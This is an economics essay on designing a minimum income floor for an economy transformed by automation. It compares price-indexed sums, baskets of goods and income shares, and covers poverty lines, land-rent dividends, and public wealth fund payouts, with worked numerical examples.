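A fixed sum guarantees a number of dollars, so the holder bears the risk of every change in prices. Some changes help her, since $20,000 in year 20 would pay for the non-land part of the basket more than twelve times over. But the land part alone would cost $80,000, so she couldn't afford a home. The sum would also have fallen from a fifth of average income to a fiftieth. Indexing it to prices shifts some of the price risk to the payer, if the index reflects what she buys.

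If the floor is a list of goods and services, whoever pays for it bears the risk that prices rise, while the recipient bears the risk that the list doesn't suit her or goes out of date. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) discusses a 1912 forecast by the Austrian writer Josef Popper-Lynkeus that a short period of compulsory labour could meet everyone's basic needs. That labour comes to about 12 hours a week when spread over a modern working life. The minimum that British people now consider acceptable would take 53 hours a week, partly because it includes modern healthcare, computers, transport and appliances, which someone still living on Popper-Lynkeus's list would lack.

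A floor set in physical quantities also protects the holder from rising prices, but only for the goods it covers. Guaranteed electricity is of little use to a person who has no home to use it in. A grant of computing time could also lose its usefulness if the holder's rivals had far more.

A holder whose floor is a share of a total bears part of the risk, since the floor rises and falls with the total. If prices stayed the same, any fall in average income in year 0 would leave a 20% share too small to buy the basket. By year 20, average income could fall by 59% before the share fell short. Choosing the wrong total is a bigger danger, because a floor of 20% of average labour income would fall from $12,000 to $10,000 by year 20 while the economy grew tenfold.

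### Poverty lines as yardsticks

The most widely used absolute standard is the World Bank's extreme poverty line, now $3.00 per person per day. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) explains how its statisticians arrived at the figure:

1. They took the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries. These typically add up the cost of a local food basket and an allowance for other needs.
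2. They converted each line into international dollars, which have the same purchasing power in every country, at 2021 prices.
3. They took the median, $3.04, which was Burkina Faso's line, and rounded it to $3.00.

By this standard, 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world's population, lived in extreme poverty in 2024, and the World Bank (2026) projects that the share will fall to 9.8% in 2026. A floor of $3 a day would be $1,095 a year, or about 5% of the basket in year 0.

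The World Bank's line of $3 a day can change by more than inflation. It replaced one of $2.15, a rise of 40%, although US prices had risen only 11% between the two base years. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) attributes most of the extra increase to several poor countries that adopted better household surveys, recorded higher consumption and raised their own poverty lines to match. If the line had only kept up with inflation, about 540 million people would have counted as extremely poor in 2024, rather than the 817 million the Bank then estimated. The India Forum's *Oops! ... The World Bank Did it Again* (2025) points out that an expert commission had advised the Bank to leave the line alone until 2030, and that the Bank has since changed it twice. Such changes are mainly a nuisance in a statistic, but if people were drawing a payment equal to the line, this revision would have raised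 it by about a quarter in real terms, and a less generous one could cut it.

Even with these revisions, a low absolute line falls further below ordinary living standards as the world gets richer. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, average consumption rose from $13 a day in 1990 to $22 in 2026. A line of $3 a day would therefore have fallen from 23% of the average to 14%. The fixed sum in the example falls in the same way, but by more.

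Some scholars want to add a global poverty line 10 or 15 times higher than the $3 a day line. The World Bank's *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed* replies that a line of $30 a day would shift attention towards people in countries like Slovakia and Hungary, and away from those in greatest need. That is a good argument for a low line when deciding where to send scarce aid, but it doesn't make $3 a day a suitable entitlement in a rich country. The Bank itself recommends national lines for national policy.

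National poverty lines in rich countries are usually relative. Eurostat's *In which EU regions are people at risk of poverty?* (2025) sets the threshold at 60% of each country's median disposable income, adjusted for household size. About 72.4 million people in the EU, or 16.3%, fell below it on their 2024 incomes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU poverty risk rate rises to 16.3%, flash data suggest little relief*. For the United Kingdom, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Households Below Average Income* (2026) gives a median of £719 a week before housing costs. The 60% line is therefore about £431, and about 16% of people were below it. After housing costs, the line is about £374 a week, and 20% of people were below it.

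A relative line tied to median income rises with living standards without anyone having to revise it, but it would be a dangerous way to define a floor in an automated economy. The Department for Work and Pensions' *How low income is measured in households below average income* uses the median rather than the mean because a few very high incomes don't affect it. If those few incomes come to include most of what the economy produces, a floor tied to the median will miss nearly all the growth.

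A floor tied to median income can shrink each time it is recalculated. Suppose that 60% of people in year 20 have no income apart from a floor of $80,000. The median income is then $80,000, so setting the floor at 60% of the median would cut it to $48,000. The next calculation would cut it to $28,800, and so on towards zero. A floor that is meant to share in growth should therefore follow mean income or total output.

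### Energy and floor space

Physical estimates start from needs and work out what it takes to meet them. *Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how much energy would give everyone on earth a decent material standard of living in 2050. Its list of requirements includes 15 square metres of floor space, 50 litres of water a day and between 5,000 and 15,000 kilometres of travel a year for each person, and a cooker, a fridge-freezer and a laptop for each household of four. The paper adds up the energy needed to make and run everything on the list with the most efficient technology available.

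The total was 15.3 gigajoules (GJ) per person per year, or about 4,250 kilowatt-hours, counting energy as it reaches the user. Country totals ranged from 13 to 18.4 GJ, mainly because climate and travel distances differ. Food and transport took about 3 GJ each. The average rose to 24 GJ if people consumed somewhat more, to 26 GJ with less advanced technology, and to 40 GJ with both.

McElroy and O'Neill got much higher figures. They estimated the energy needed to provide a similar list of decent living standards through the supply chains that served British consumers in 2012, and got 89 GJ. This estimate included no spending on beds, furniture or a police force. A second estimate started from a minimum budget that members of the British public had drawn up in group discussions, and added education, public services and the upkeep of buildings and equipment. It came to 165 GJ, compared with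 actual British use of 255 GJ.

Two differences in method account for most of the gap between 15 and 89 GJ. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues assume a world rebuilt with the best equipment, whereas McElroy and O'Neill keep the economy as it was. McElroy and O'Neill also trace spending through whole supply chains, which captures indirect energy use that an itemised list can miss. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that itemised models tend to underestimate energy use. The 15 GJ figure is therefore best read as what a decent life could require after such a rebuilding, and a government that promised it today could leave people without enough heating.

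It would be safer to promise what the energy is for, such as a warm home, than a quantity of energy. The payer then saves money by insulating the home, whereas with a fixed quantity the holder has to find the savings, often in a building she doesn't own. A guaranteed quantity of power is still useful where data centres can outbid households for electricity. The energy an economy needs to give everyone a decent life also depends heavily on how much more the better-off use, as Millward-Hopkins shows in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*.

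### What people can do with the same resources

All these units measure what people receive. In his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen argued that this is the wrong thing to equalise, because people differ in what they can do with the same resources. A wheelchair user with a large income still can't board a bus that has no ramp. Sen proposed looking at capabilities, meaning what a person has a real opportunity to do or be, such as moving around, staying healthy or taking part in the life of the community. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed the idea into a list of ten central capabilities. She argued that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each, and that plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another.

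Asking people how satisfied they are would not solve the problem, since people often adapt to bad circumstances. The usual measures would not solve it either. For example, McElroy and O'Neill note that the British public's minimum budgets leave out the needs of people with disabilities.

In the example economy, 100,000 people have disabilities that cost them $20,000 a year each. In year 0, a floor of $20,000 buys the whole basket for most people, but someone in this group spends all of it on care and equipment before buying any food. Giving each of them a $20,000 supplement adds $2 billion to the $20 billion cost of the basic floor.

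The supplement also needs the right unit. The example has so far held these extra costs at $20,000, but suppose $5,000 of that pays for the land under a larger, accessible home. By year 20, the land would cost $100,000 and the other extras $1,500, so a supplement fixed at $20,000 would cover only about a fifth of the total.

As with Otsuka's reading of the proviso, somebody has to assess who qualifies for the supplement. The test should be disability, not income. A wrong decision would still do harm, but the person would keep the basic floor that pays for food and rent. Accessible buildings and transport reduce the number of assessments, because they help people without anyone having to claim.

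### Enough, or a share of what others have

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it matters morally whether each person has enough, and that if everyone does, it does not matter morally whether some have more. In one of his examples, ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, but only 40 units are available. If the medicine were divided equally, each person would get four units and all ten would die, whereas giving five units each to eight people could save those eight. Frankfurt also thought that comparing yourself with others distracts you from working out what you need for your own life.

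O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to AI in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They argue that an economy should aim for enough for everyone within environmental limits, and that pursuing endless growth with advanced AI is dangerous. They also argue that extra income does little for people's wellbeing once their needs are met. On this view, the basket is the right floor in year 20, and nobody has grounds to complain that it is only 8% of average income.

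The usual objection to a sufficiency floor is that what counts as enough depends on what others have. Adam Smith observed that a labourer in eighteenth-century Britain would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the ancient Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Sen concluded from such cases that the capability to appear in public without shame is an absolute need, but that the goods required to meet it vary between societies. This answers much of the objection, because the floor's list of goods can be updated as social standards change. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Households living below a Minimum Income Standard* describes the Minimum Income Standard as a publicly defined benchmark for a dignified minimum, with budgets that include small sums for eating out and travelling within the country.

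Scarce sites are harder to deal with, because people compete for them. If there are 1,000 homes within reach of the best hospital, making everyone richer doesn't create another. Whether a person can outbid others for one depends on her income relative to theirs. In year 0, someone living on the floor has one-fifth as much as the average person. By year 20 she has one-fiftieth as much under the fixed sum, one-twelfth under the basket, and still one-fifth under the 20% share. A basket can protect her to some extent by specifying the home's location as well as its size, but whoever pays for the basket then has to outbid others for that home.

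No kind of floor deals with political influence. Suppose in year 20 everyone gets the $200,000 share and 1,000 people own everything else. Each of those owners would receive about $800 million a year, roughly 4,000 times the floor, and could easily outspend everyone else in an election. Limits on political spending, or on how much anyone can own, would address this more directly than a larger floor.

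The basket is the better minimum because it is the only one of the three that guarantees people can live on it. A modest share can then let them benefit from growth. For example, everyone could receive the cost of the basket or 10% of average income, whichever is higher. That gives $20,000 in year 0 and $100,000 in year 20. The payer bears more risk than under either rule alone, but in year 20 the basket is such a small share of total income that the guarantee is affordable.

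### Who counts

If a floor compensates people for being shut out of resources, residence is a better test than citizenship. Property law binds foreign workers as much as citizens, and both lose their wages to the same machines. But paying every new arrival in full would give people a strong reason to move wherever the floor is highest. Entitlement could instead build up over five years of residence, by a fifth of the floor each year. New arrivals would still need emergency help in the meantime.

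**Children.** A child needs the floor as much as an adult does, but usually costs less. The Department for Work and Pensions weights the first adult in a household at 0.67, a second adult at 0.33 and a child under 14 at 0.2. If an adult living alone needs $20,000, a couple with two young children needs about $42,000 on this scale, but four full payments would give them $80,000. Paying couples less per head would reduce the cost, but officials would have to check who lives with whom, and a person who wanted to leave a partner might not have the money. It is simpler to pay every adult the same and each child a smaller amount. If the floor also includes an equal share of natural resources, the child owns a full share, and a trustee can save what the household doesn't need.

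People alive today can't pay people who don't exist yet, but they can give each person a claim from birth and avoid selling the assets that back the floor to fund larger payments now.

**People in countries without AI firms.** O'Neill and colleagues point out that AI supply chains rely on minerals and insecure data work from poorer countries, while a few companies in rich ones capture the value. A government can't easily tax profits that companies earn elsewhere, so a purely national floor would leave out the people who have least. A low worldwide floor might be a realistic starting point, though a full one is not. The World Bank's *Poverty* estimates that 811 million people are in extreme poverty in 2026, consuming $1.95 a day on average. Raising each of them to $3 a day with perfectly targeted payments would cost about $310 billion a year in international dollars, or around half a percent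 of world consumption. Real payments would miss some people and reach others who don't need them, so the cost would be higher.

### How population growth dilutes a fixed total

If a scheme divides a fixed total equally, each person's payment shrinks as the population grows. For example, $20 billion divided among a million people is $20,000 each. If the population grows by 2% a year, there are 1.49 million people after 20 years and the payment is about $13,500. To keep the payment from falling, the total must grow at least as fast as the population. A floor stated as a sum or a basket of goods per person avoids this dilution, but the payer has to find more money for every birth and every arrival.

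Defining the total as a share of national income helps only if extra people add to income, and they add less as automation advances. Suppose the population of the example economy rises by 10%, the newcomers bring no capital, and workers earn what they contribute. In year 0, when labour earns 60% of income, output rises by about 6% and average income falls by nearly 4%. In year 20, when labour earns 5%, output rises by only about 0.5% and average income falls by almost 9%, so a 20% share drops from $200,000 to about $183,000 per person. Because each newcomer reduces existing holders' shares by more as the economy automates, holders have a growing financial reason to keep others out. A government should expect this when it writes the rules on residence.

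## Paying an equal share of land and natural resource value

A government could give everyone an equal share of natural resources without dividing up land. It would charge the holders of land, minerals and radio spectrum the annual value of those resources and pay the money out equally. Steiner's argument for equal shares supports this kind of payment. The size of the payment would depend on how well assessors can separate the value of land from the value of buildings, and on how much income land earns once machines do most of the work.

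### Where rent comes from

The English economist David Ricardo gave the standard account of rent in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He defined rent as what a farmer pays for the soil itself, excluding any payment for buildings, fences or drainage. In his example, three plots yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn (a quarter is an old measure of grain) for the same labour and equipment.

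As long as the best plot can feed everyone, similar land is free and nobody pays rent. Once the population needs the second plot, a farmer does equally well by working it rent-free or by paying 10 quarters to use the first, so the first plot's owner can charge 10. When farmers start using the third plot, rent rises to 20 quarters on the first and 10 on the second, while the third earns none.

The same reasoning applies in a city, where the advantage is usually location. If a café beside a station earns $30,000 a year more than an identical café on the edge of town, the owner of the station site can charge up to $30,000 a year more in rent.

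Ricardo concluded that high corn prices cause high rents, not the other way round. The price of corn has to cover the cost of growing it on the worst land in use, where farmers pay no rent. If landlords gave up their rents, some farmers would become rich, but corn would cost the same.

### Paine and George

The idea of paying people their share of rent is older than Ricardo's theory. In his 1797 pamphlet *Agrarian Justice*, Thomas Paine argued that the earth was originally the common property of the human race. He thought cultivation had made land ten times as valuable, and that this increase belonged to the cultivators and their heirs. But every owner of cultivated land still owed the community a "ground-rent" for the land itself. Paine proposed using this rent to pay everyone £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50. Rich people would receive the payments too, because he regarded the money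 as compensation for a lost inheritance, not as charity.

Paine proposed taking a tenth of all property when its owner died, and more if it went to distant relatives or strangers, instead of charging for land every year. He thought it impossible to separate the soil from its improvements. He put England's property at £1.3 billion and assumed that a thirtieth of it changed hands through death each year, so he expected to raise about £5.7 million a year. His plan avoided the need to value land separately, but it meant taxing ships and furniture too.

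The American journalist Henry George wanted to tax land directly. In *Progress and Poverty* (1879), he asked why poverty persisted in the cities that were growing richest. He argued that workers can't earn much more than they would on the best land still available for free. As population and productivity grow, people have to use worse sites, and landowners collect the difference. Owners who keep good sites empty in the hope of higher prices make the problem worse. George proposed letting owners keep their land but taxing away nearly all the rent, to replace other taxes and pay for public services. He also considered the extreme case in which machines do all the work, and expected wages and interest to fall to nothing and all income to go to landowners as rent.

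### Why a tax on rent leaves the land in use

If the government takes 18 of the 20 quarters that Ricardo's first plot earns in rent, the owner is still better off letting the plot for the remaining 2 than leaving it idle. The owner can't pass the tax on to the tenant either, because a farmer facing a higher charge would move to the third plot. By contrast, a 10% tax on every harvest would take 8 quarters from the third plot, which earns no rent, so its farmer might stop farming it.

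The government could even collect all the rent and share it out. If three families each own and farm one plot, they end up with equal incomes:

| | Harvest | Rent collected | Equal share of rent | Family's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plot | 100 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| Second plot | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Third plot | 80 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

If a fourth family had no land, each of the four would receive 7.5 quarters. The landless family would have a small income, and the other three would still have the same reasons to farm well.

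Although the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land, it does reduce the price. If a site earns a steady rent R and buyers want a return of r, they will pay R/r for it. An annual tax at a rate t on the site's price lowers the price to

P = R/(r + t).

A site that earns $10,000 a year in rent sells for $200,000 before the tax if buyers require a 5% return. A 5% tax cuts the price to $100,000 and raises $5,000 a year. Collecting 90% of the rent would take a 45% tax, and the site would sell for only $20,000. The price approaches zero as the tax approaches the full rent, so a government that wants most of the rent should base the charge on estimated rents instead of sale prices.

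The supply of some natural resources does respond to taxes. Korinek and Lockwood note that known deposits of rare earths are fixed at any given time, but exploration can add to them. A charge on minerals should therefore leave explorers enough to cover the cost and risk of searching. Similarly, a developer who builds a new town creates much of the value of its land, and might not build it if the government took all that value.

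### From land values to a payment

A land dividend would take five steps:

1. List the country's natural resources, including building sites, farmland, minerals, water and spectrum, and record who holds each one.
2. Estimate what each site would rent for if it were empty but its surroundings stayed the same.
3. Charge the holder most of that amount every year. For spectrum, an auction can set the charge.
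4. Subtract the cost of running the scheme and divide the rest by the number of people entitled to a share.
5. Revalue the resources every year or two, so that the charge follows rents up and down.

Because the estimate excludes the value of buildings, an owner who adds a floor to a house pays nothing extra. The owner of an empty lot next door pays as much as if the lot had a house on it, and so has a reason to build or sell.

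Mines need different treatment from land because minerals run out. Ricardo didn't count payments for coal as rent, because the buyer takes the coal away for good. If a government paid out all its mineral revenue each year, people born after the mine was empty would get nothing from it. To give them a share, the government would have to invest part of the money.

The second step is the hardest. The best evidence of a site's value is the sale of an empty plot nearby, or of a house bought to be knocked down. Such sales are rare in built-up areas, so assessors often subtract the value of the building from the price of the whole property. Suppose a house sells for $500,000 and would cost $350,000 to rebuild. If the assessor estimates that wear has taken 20% off the building's value, the building is valued at $280,000 and the land at $220,000. But if wear has actually taken 30%, the land is worth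 $255,000, and the assessor's figure is 14% too low. Where there are many sales, a statistical model can estimate how prices vary with location after allowing for the size, age and condition of the buildings. Farmland can be harder to value because, as *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) points out, farmland and its irrigation system don't have separate prices.

Overestimating a site's rent does more damage than underestimating it. If the charge is above the true rent, nobody will want to own the site, and the land may go to waste. A charge below the true rent only lets the owner keep some money that should have been shared. Charging 85% of estimated rent would leave room for an overestimate of up to about 17%, but it would reduce the dividend in the example economy to $4,250 in year 0 and $85,000 in year 20.

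### Letting owners name the price

Owners could also value their property themselves. In *Radical Markets* (2018), the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl propose that owners declare a price, pay a yearly tax on it, and sell to anyone who offers that price. Declaring a lower price reduces the tax but increases the risk of having to sell.

Owners declare their true value if the tax rate equals the yearly chance that someone will buy at that price. Suppose an owner thinks her site is worth $200,000, and the tax rate and the chance of a sale are both 5%. Adding $1,000 to the declared price costs her $50 in tax and earns her an extra $50 on average from a possible sale, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If the tax rate is higher than the chance of a sale, she does better by declaring less than the site is worth to her.

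Self-assessment is unsuitable for collecting nearly all the rent, which could require a rate of 45%. At that rate, owners would have to name prices far below what their sites were worth to them, and many would lose property they wanted to keep. The method also values a site together with its buildings, so part of the tax would fall on the buildings and discourage improvements. The strongest objection is that anyone with enough money could buy a family out of its home at any time, and people who need a baseline entitlement are least able to protect themselves by declaring a high price. Self-assessment would be better suited to spectrum licences and empty commercial sites.

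### Denmark, Estonia and Taiwan

All three places tax land separately from buildings, so a land tax is possible in practice. None collects close to the full rent, and they spend the money on public services instead of paying it out as a dividend.

Denmark provides the best evidence that landowners can't pass the tax on. In 2007, it merged most of its municipalities into larger ones, each of which had to set a single land tax rate. Many owners' rates therefore rose or fell for reasons unrelated to the local housing market. *Land Tax Changes and Full Capitalisation* (Høj, Jørgensen and Schou, 2018) found that house prices moved by about the full present value of the change in future tax payments. Buyers paid less where the tax had risen, so whoever owned the land when the rate changed bore nearly the whole cost. The changes were small compared with a tax on the full rent, so the study doesn't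 show how well markets would work under one.

Denmark has had more trouble with valuation. In 2013, the authorities suspended regular valuations, which had been criticized as inaccurate, and for years taxed people on old figures while building a new system. The tax raises around 1% of national income.

Estonia has taxed land but not buildings since 1993. It did not carry out a general revaluation between 2001 and 2022, although land prices rose enormously. In 2013, it exempted the land under most owner-occupied homes, and when it introduced new values, it also limited how fast bills could rise. Similar delays in revaluation would greatly reduce a land dividend in the example economy. If the government were still using year 0 values in year 20, everyone would receive $5,000 instead of $100,000.

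Taiwan has tried a form of self-assessment, following a proposal by Sun Yat-sen, the first president of the Republic of China. Sun wanted landowners to declare what their land was worth, with the government free to buy it at that price. Taiwan's government instead publishes an official value, and most owners' declarations have to stay within 20% of it to count in full. The government rarely buys land at the declared price. Official values for the yearly tax have been far below market prices, and owner-occupiers pay a much lower rate than large landowners. Taiwan also taxes the increase in a site's value when it is sold, but owners can postpone that tax by not selling.

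Officials in these countries could have measured land values better than they did. The larger obstacle seems to be that voters who own homes dislike revaluations. A dividend might change this, because rising land values would increase every voter's payment as well as some voters' tax bills.

### How much income would land earn?

George's prediction that rent would take everything has a modern version. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, start from an economy in which machines can do exactly the same work as people:

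Y = F(K, H + M).

At first, an extra machine that does human work lowers wages and raises the return on ordinary capital by the same total amount. Businesses can then build more ordinary capital to work alongside the machines, and wages may recover. But if production also needs land, businesses bid against one another for a fixed supply, real wages fall and landowners receive the gains. Even if production needs no land, workers need somewhere to live, and richer people can outbid them for the best locations.

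The growth of land's share of income depends on how easily other inputs can replace land. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when replacement is difficult. With a formula of the kind used in the Growiec model and a fixed amount of land,

land's share = starting share × (growth in output)^(1/σ − 1).

If land starts with 5% of income and output grows tenfold, land's share rises to 50% when σ is 0.5, stays at 5% when σ is 1, and falls to 1.6% when σ is 2. The example economy's 10% share corresponds to a σ of about 0.77.

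Trammell and Patel put natural resources at around 5% of world income. They see few signs that this share is rising and think it may stay low for a long time, but they expect it to approach 100% eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world. They therefore disagree with Korinek and Stiglitz mainly about when land becomes the bottleneck. The timing matters a great deal to someone who has lost her wage and needs the dividend now.

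New technology could also reduce the need for land. Ricardo showed that rents fall if better farming lets the first two plots grow all the corn that people need. The third plot goes out of use, and total rent drops from 30 quarters to 10. He expected population growth to eventually raise rents again. Korinek and Stiglitz add that as land becomes more expensive, inventors have more reason to look for ways to use less of it.

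The 5% figure leaves out most of the value of urban land. In a footnote, Trammell and Patel say that the share is much higher if urban land is included. Kumhof, Tideman and colleagues, in *Post-Corona Balanced-Budget Super-Stimulus*, find that land makes up more than half of nonfinancial assets in the United States. This is a share of wealth, not income, but it suggests a larger tax base. For example, if nonfinancial assets were worth four times national income, half of them were land, and land earned 4% a year, then land would earn 8% of national income. *Land is back, it should be taxed, it can be taxed* (2021) reports that housing wealth in some countries has grown from about one year's GDP after the Second World War to between two and four years' GDP, although this includes the value of the buildings.

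Urban land is valuable mainly because people want to be near one another, and it isn't clear that this would remain true under automation. The Schalkenbach Foundation, which promotes George's ideas, says that landlords in San Francisco absorbed much of the wealth from the technology boom. But the people bidding up those rents had well-paid jobs nearby. Trammell and Patel expect closeness to other people to matter less once machines do the work. They note that the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so there is plenty of cheap land for robot factories. People may still pay a lot to live by the beach, in a good neighbourhood or near their friends. Land's 10% share in year 20 is therefore plausible, but a government shouldn't rely on it.

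### Data centres, spectrum and chips

A data centre needs a lot of electricity but not an especially large site. Trammell and Patel argue that American firms are building data centres in the Gulf states because of the region's oil, not its workers. The value of oil in the ground, a windy hillside or a river suitable for a dam is a natural resource rent, but the value of electricity itself is not, because people have to build the power station. Growiec and colleagues note that an energy tax would be easy to administer, since meters already measure usage. But it would also discourage useful power stations, so it is a poor substitute for charging for the sites and fuels.

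Radio spectrum is a good candidate for a charge because nobody made it and two users can't broadcast on the same frequency in the same place without interfering. But it would add little to a dividend. A record US auction in 2021 raised about $81 billion, or roughly $245 for each resident. Invested at 5%, that would pay each person about $12 a year. Satellite orbits are also limited, but no country owns them. Governments register satellite positions and frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, and pay no rent for them.

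Chips may be scarce for years, but companies can make more of them. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) compare taxing computing hardware to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Taxing away all the income from chips, as though they were land, would stop anyone from making the next generation. A government could limit the number of chips by selling permits, but the permits would be valuable because of the limit, not because chips are a natural resource.

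Datasets are harder to classify. Korinek and Lockwood include unique datasets among the possible sources of rent because some, such as a complete record of a city's traffic in 2020, can't be collected again. A tax on the income from existing records wouldn't reduce their number, but companies that expected the same tax on future records would have less reason to keep them. People also produced the data, so the argument for sharing the value of land because nobody made it doesn't apply. If the owners of a dataset owe anyone a share of its value, the people it describes have a better claim than the general public.

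### When the dividend covers the basket

In the example economy, the dividend grows from $5,000 in year 0, enough to buy a quarter of the floor basket, to $100,000 in year 20, more than the whole basket costs. If land prices rise and other prices fall at steady rates, the dividend first covers the basket after about ten and a half years. At year 5, it is about $10,600 and pays for 61% of the basket. People who lost their jobs early in the transition would need another source of income.

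The dividend keeps up with housing costs because the same rents determine both. Suppose there are several types of land, such as city sites and farmland. For each type, let p be the yearly rent of one hectare, a the number of hectares per person in the country, and q the number of hectares in the basket. Then

equal share = the sum of p × a over all types

land cost of the basket = the sum of p × q over all types.

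If the basket uses no more of any type of land than the average amount per person (q ≤ a), the share covers the basket's land cost at any level of rents.

The weaker condition is that the land in the basket is worth no more than the average person's share. In the example economy, it is worth 80% of that share. As long as all rents rise in the same proportion, the remaining 20% is available for everything else. That remainder is $1,000 in year 0, when the other goods cost $16,000. By year 20, the remainder is $20,000 and the other goods cost $1,600.

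The following table applies this to the different values of σ, assuming that average income is $1 million in each case and that land prices move in line with land income.

| How easily other inputs replace land | Land's share of income, year 20 | Dividend | Cost of the basket | Share of the basket it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (σ = 0.5) | 50% | $500,000 | $401,600 | 125% |
| As in the example economy (σ = 0.77) | 10% | $100,000 | $81,600 | 123% |
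| σ = 1 | 5% | $50,000 | $41,600 | 120% |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 1.6% | $15,800 | $14,200 | 111% |

Trammell and Patel's low land share is therefore less of a problem for a floor than for an attempt to equalise incomes, because cheap land also makes the basket cheap. Even if land prices didn't rise, the dividend would be $5,000 and the basket would cost $5,600, so the government would have to find another $600 a person, out of an average income of $1 million. The size of this gap depends heavily on other prices falling by 90%. If they didn't fall, a low land share would leave a large gap.

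The result also depends on the government collecting most of the rent. If it collects 85%, the year 20 dividend of $85,000 still covers the basket, but at 80% the dividend falls $1,600 short.

Rents may also rise unevenly. If housing land became 25 times as expensive and land as a whole 20 times, the basket would cost $101,600, slightly more than the full dividend. Zoning rules that prevent new housing could easily have this effect. But if data centres pushed up the value of remote sites with good power supplies, the dividend would rise by more than the cost of housing.

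Population growth, a more predictable problem, reduces each person's share of any fixed total. If the basket contains a fixed quantity of land, growth of 25% would use up the 20% margin and leave nothing for other goods. At 2% a year, this would take about 11 years. Building more homes on each site would delay it by reducing the land the basket needs.

### Owners who bought in good faith

The most serious moral objection to taking the full rent is that most owners paid for their land. Someone who spent $200,000 of her savings on a site last year could lose all of it, while the person who sold it to her keeps the money. She broke no rule, and the state had encouraged her to think the land was hers. Paine agreed that present owners were not at fault, which was one reason he wanted to tax property when it passed to an heir.

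George opposed compensation, arguing that long possession can't turn a wrong into a right. Mill, in *On Rent* (1848), also wrote that landowners claim a share of output by owning something that neither they nor anyone else produced. But a recent buyer has not gained from this. She used her wages to buy the right to future rents, and a shareholder who bought at the same time would keep his investment. It would be unfair to make her bear a loss that previous owners avoided.

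The dividend compensates many owners. Someone who owns the average amount of land by value pays $5,000 and receives $5,000 in year 0, and the two amounts rise together. People who own less than the average gain, and only those who own more lose. But even an average owner might have a mortgage larger than the remaining value of her property, and she couldn't sell her future dividends to pay it off. A government would have to deal with these debts before starting the program.

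Introducing the tax gradually spares existing owners only part of the loss. Suppose a site earns a constant $10,000 a year, the required return is 5%, and the government raises the charge in equal steps from nothing to the full rent over 20 years. The owner still loses about 65% of the site's value on the day of the announcement, because buyers take the future charges into account. Owners with valuable land but little cash could postpone payment until they sell or die. Denmark lets homeowners defer some of their land tax in this way, and its 2024 reform also gave existing owners a rebate that ends when they sell.

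A better approach, which Mill proposed later in the same treatise, is to leave owners with today's rents and take only the increase. Land in the example economy earns $5,000 a person in year 0, so at a 5% return it is worth $100,000 a person if nobody expects rents to rise. The government could let owners keep that $5,000 every year and still have $95,000 for each person's dividend in year 20, enough to buy the whole basket. It would have nothing to pay out in year 0, but even the full dividend would buy only a quarter of the basket then.

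This works only if the government acts before buyers expect rents to rise. If everyone in year 0 knew that rents would rise steadily to 20 times their starting level and then stay there, land would already cost about $1.1 million per person, and fully compensating owners at that price would use up the entire gain. The longer a government waits while investors buy land in anticipation of automation, the more of the future rent it will owe to people who can say they paid for it.

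## Paying a dividend from a public wealth fund

A land dividend leaves out most of the income in an automated economy. In year 20 of the example, land earns $100,000 per person and capital earns $850,000. A public wealth fund, which the state owns, can give everyone a claim on some of the capital income. A fund that held a tenth of all capital could pay each person $3,500 in year 0 and $85,000 in year 20.

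Many governments have public wealth funds, but few send people money from them. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend. Texas and New Mexico use their funds mainly for education (Fortune, 2026), and Norway spends its fund's returns on public services.

### What goes into the fund

Most large funds began with revenue from oil or minerals that the state already owned. A government without such resources can save part of its tax revenue, borrow money to invest, accept shares as a gift or make companies hand them over.

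Borrowing to invest adds little to the dividend unless the sums are enormous. If the US government borrowed $1 trillion at 2% above inflation and earned 4% above inflation, it would gain $20 billion a year, or about $59 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Taxpayers would still owe the $1 trillion if the investments failed. Taking shares in a company avoids the debt, because the company's existing owners bear the cost.

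A fund is safer with small stakes in thousands of companies than with holdings in only a few, because the Growiec model leaves it unclear how the gains from automation will divide between hardware and AI software. If the fund owns both, along with land and the businesses that use AI, its managers don't have to predict which will gain more.

### How much it can pay out

A fund can pay out its real return, meaning what it earns after inflation, without shrinking. If it earns 7% while prices rise by 3%, its real return is about 4%. Let F be the fund's value in constant prices, r its real return and p the fraction it pays out each year. A year later the fund is worth

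F × (1 + r − p).

If p is larger than r, the fund loses purchasing power every year, and so do its payments. The table shows the yearly payments from a $100 billion fund with a real return of 4%, in constant prices.

| Payout rate | First payment | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $3.0 billion | $3.7 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 4% | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
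| 5% | $5.0 billion | $4.1 billion | $3.0 billion |
| 8% | $8.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.0 billion |

A 5% payout provides larger annual payments than a 4% payout for about 22 years and smaller ones after that. Population growth lowers the payout rate a fund can sustain. If the number of recipients grows by 1% a year, 3% is the highest rate that keeps each person's payment from falling.

Returns also vary from year to year. If a fund pays out a fixed percentage of its current value, it never runs out, but the payments fall whenever its value does. Paying a fixed sum keeps payments steady but can empty the fund. Many funds compromise by paying a percentage of their average value over several years. With a five-year average, a crash of 40% with no recovery would cut the payment by 8% in the first year and by the full 40% only in the fifth. That gives households time to adjust, but a government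 that wanted to keep the floor from falling would still need other money.

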